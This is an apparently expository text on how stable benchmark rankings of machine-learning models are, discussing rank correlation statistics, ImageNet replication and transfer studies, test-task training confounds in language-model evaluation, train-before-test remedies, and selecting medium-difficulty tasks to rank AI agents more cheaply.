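Suppose ten methods keep their places on a new dataset except that the top two swap. *Spearman's rank correlation* is based on $d$, the number of places each method moves:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.988.$$

Kendall's tau is also high, at $(44-1)/45 \approx 0.956$. Yet the new dataset contradicts the claim that matters most to the winner's inventors, that their method ranks first. If the methods in third and fourth place also swapped, as did those in fifth and sixth and those in seventh and eighth, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.952.

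A wide range of scores makes correlations look high. Let $a$ be the standard deviation of the models' general accuracy, and $e$ that of the extra gains and losses each model has on a new dataset. If the two are independent, the correlation between general accuracy and accuracy on the new dataset is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+e^2}}.$$

With $a = 8$ points and $e = 1$ point, the correlation is 0.99. For a group of leading models with $a = 0.5$, it is only 0.45. In the same data, the correlation can therefore be near-perfect across all models but weak among those someone would seriously consider using.

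The models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original ImageNet images. At the top, PNASNet led NASNet-A by 0.4 points, and the fitted line predicts a lead of 0.44 points on the new images. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the 10,000 new images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.32 points. The new test set was too small to show which model was better, so the fact that they swapped places on it is not evidence of overfitting.

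ImageNot has similar limits. Salaudeen and Hardt deliberately included some designs with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. When they trained each design three times on CIFAR-10, most of the best ones had overlapping error bars. Designs with similar accuracy may therefore have ranked in the expected order on ImageNot partly by chance.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reassessed ImageNet's labels and found that models' scores under the original and new labels were strongly related for the less accurate half of the models, but less so among the best. Several models' answers matched the new labels better than the original labels did, so part of a small lead on the original labels could come from reproducing their mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet rankings are also largely consistent across metrics, but that finer comparisons depend on the metric.

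Agreement between rankings can disappear even among models that aren't ranked close together. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-trained models for six practical tasks. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on these tasks when the comparison included old models such as AlexNet. The table covers only models with ImageNet accuracy above 70% and gives each task's metric on a scale from 0 to 100.

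| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Locating proteins in cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap images | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Recognising diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These models span 13 points of ImageNet accuracy, a much larger range than the improvements most papers claim. Each correlation is uncertain because it is based on fewer than 19 models, and the satellite task was nearly solved, with accuracies around 99%. But this doesn't explain the result for eye disease, where more training data and more varied images improved accuracy but newer network designs did not.

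The source of the images may explain why ImageNot's results were so different. Fang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of whether ImageNet progress carries over mostly used images from the web. ImageNot's images also come from the web, although its classes are unfamiliar. A hospital with retinal scans should therefore not expect the ImageNet order to hold among good models.

### Who tuned the models

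The ImageNet rankings have an advantage over the table in Cedar's paper because each design's inventors wanted it to win and tuned it accordingly, whereas Cedar's inventors had no such interest in tuning Birch. Recht and colleagues drew on this tuning by using published code and, where possible, models that others had already trained.

The experiment by Recht and colleagues is strong evidence against overfitting to test sets, but it doesn't show that the comparisons of methods were fair, because new test data can't reveal whether some methods were tuned more than others.

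Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the models on ImageNot, but not all with the same techniques. The settings they list for the top three designs include training on blended images and averaging the model's weights over time, while those for the other six include neither. Both techniques can improve many kinds of network, so the ImageNot results support the ranking of designs together with their usual training recipes, but can't show how much of the top three's lead comes from the designs themselves.

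### Unequal preparation for the test

Hardt thinks rankings of language models lack the stability rankings had in the ImageNet era, for two reasons. Adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models, and developers train on different data, some of which resembles the test much more closely than the rest.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call the second problem *training on the test task*. A model may never have seen the test questions but still have practiced on many of the same kind. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading.

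They compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To separate the effect of preparation from that of computing power, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ the computation used in pretraining, $c$ the point at which models start to do better than chance, and $r$ the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. They then gave every model the same extra training on relevant questions and fitted the formula again.

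| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra training over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups after more training for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show that extra training alone created a lead about as large as the newer models', and that training both groups removed it. Preparation is therefore a very plausible explanation for the newer models' lead, although developers keep most of their training data secret. The lead also depended on the question format. On two other benchmarks, there was no clear difference between newer and older models until the questions were converted to multiple-choice, as in MMLU.

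### Equal training before the test

The proposed remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, this means the average share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks rose from 76% to 88%.

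This should also make combined rankings less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The extra training doesn't seem to be the only reason for the agreement. Ranking the models without instruction training by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning already gave a similar order, with an average tau of 0.78.

But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. After equal training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, and it rose with pretraining compute. Much of the restored agreement may therefore come from large models beating small ones. The experiment doesn't show that the method can reliably order two models of similar size from competing companies. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the average tau may be lower on benchmarks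 in general.

The remedy also has practical problems. Many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. The choice of training data can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

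They propose a version that needs only one question with a known answer. The model is first trained on that question by reinforcement learning, then on the test questions without their answers, with a reward for matching its own most common answer. The result varied by less than a point across three choices of the first question. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the test questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

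Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained to reason. In the published results, those versions led by an average of 27 points. When the models were given equal preparation, the lead nearly disappeared, although a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. They conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task.

Zhang and colleagues' result more strongly supports a narrower conclusion, that a procedure requiring little compute can produce most of the gain. Several of the compared methods also use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the preparation gives the original model some of the same treatment. The gain may still be useful. A comparison after equal training is relevant to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, while someone who will use a model as released needs the ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues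 likewise recommend comparing models after equal training in addition to testing them directly.

### Ranking agents with fewer tasks

If rankings are more stable than scores, testers may be able to save money by running only part of a benchmark. This matters most for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one run of an agent on a set of 50 programming tasks typically costs $163, and that the most expensive run cost $1,600.

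Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails can't help rank the agents. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, a standard measure of how informative the result is about the agent's ability is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a 50% chance of success and only about 0.05 for a 5% chance.

On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings on the shortened and full benchmarks for several ways of choosing the same number of tasks. The table also includes an eighth benchmark, SciCode, where the rule works badly because only four of the 65 tasks are of medium difficulty.

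| Tasks kept | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Medium difficulty | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

Ndzomga also tested agents whose *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, was absent from the data used to choose the tasks. Kendall's tau was still 0.80, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less accurate, the same pattern as with the new ImageNet photographs. But the 0.80 comes from the selection method that worked best on each benchmark, so the winner's curse probably makes it slightly too high. The average over all methods was 0.73, or about 87% of pairs.

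These correlations also overstate how well a short test would agree with an independent one, because the full score includes the selected tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two halves whose scores vary equally and are uncorrelated. The score on either half would still have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the total. The short and full rankings also use the same runs, so an agent that was lucky on the selected tasks benefits in both.

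Ndzomga ranked 101 agents on Terminal-Bench and found that a ranking based on only 39 of the 89 tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. Yet Zeng and colleagues, comparing four methods on the same benchmark, found that a single run of each identified the best method only a third of the time. The two results are compatible because Ndzomga's agents varied widely in ability, while the true differences between the four methods were small.

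A shortened benchmark can also become outdated. When much stronger agents appear, tasks of medium difficulty become easy and no longer distinguish the best agents from one another. Ndzomga therefore recommends returning to the full benchmark after agents improve greatly.
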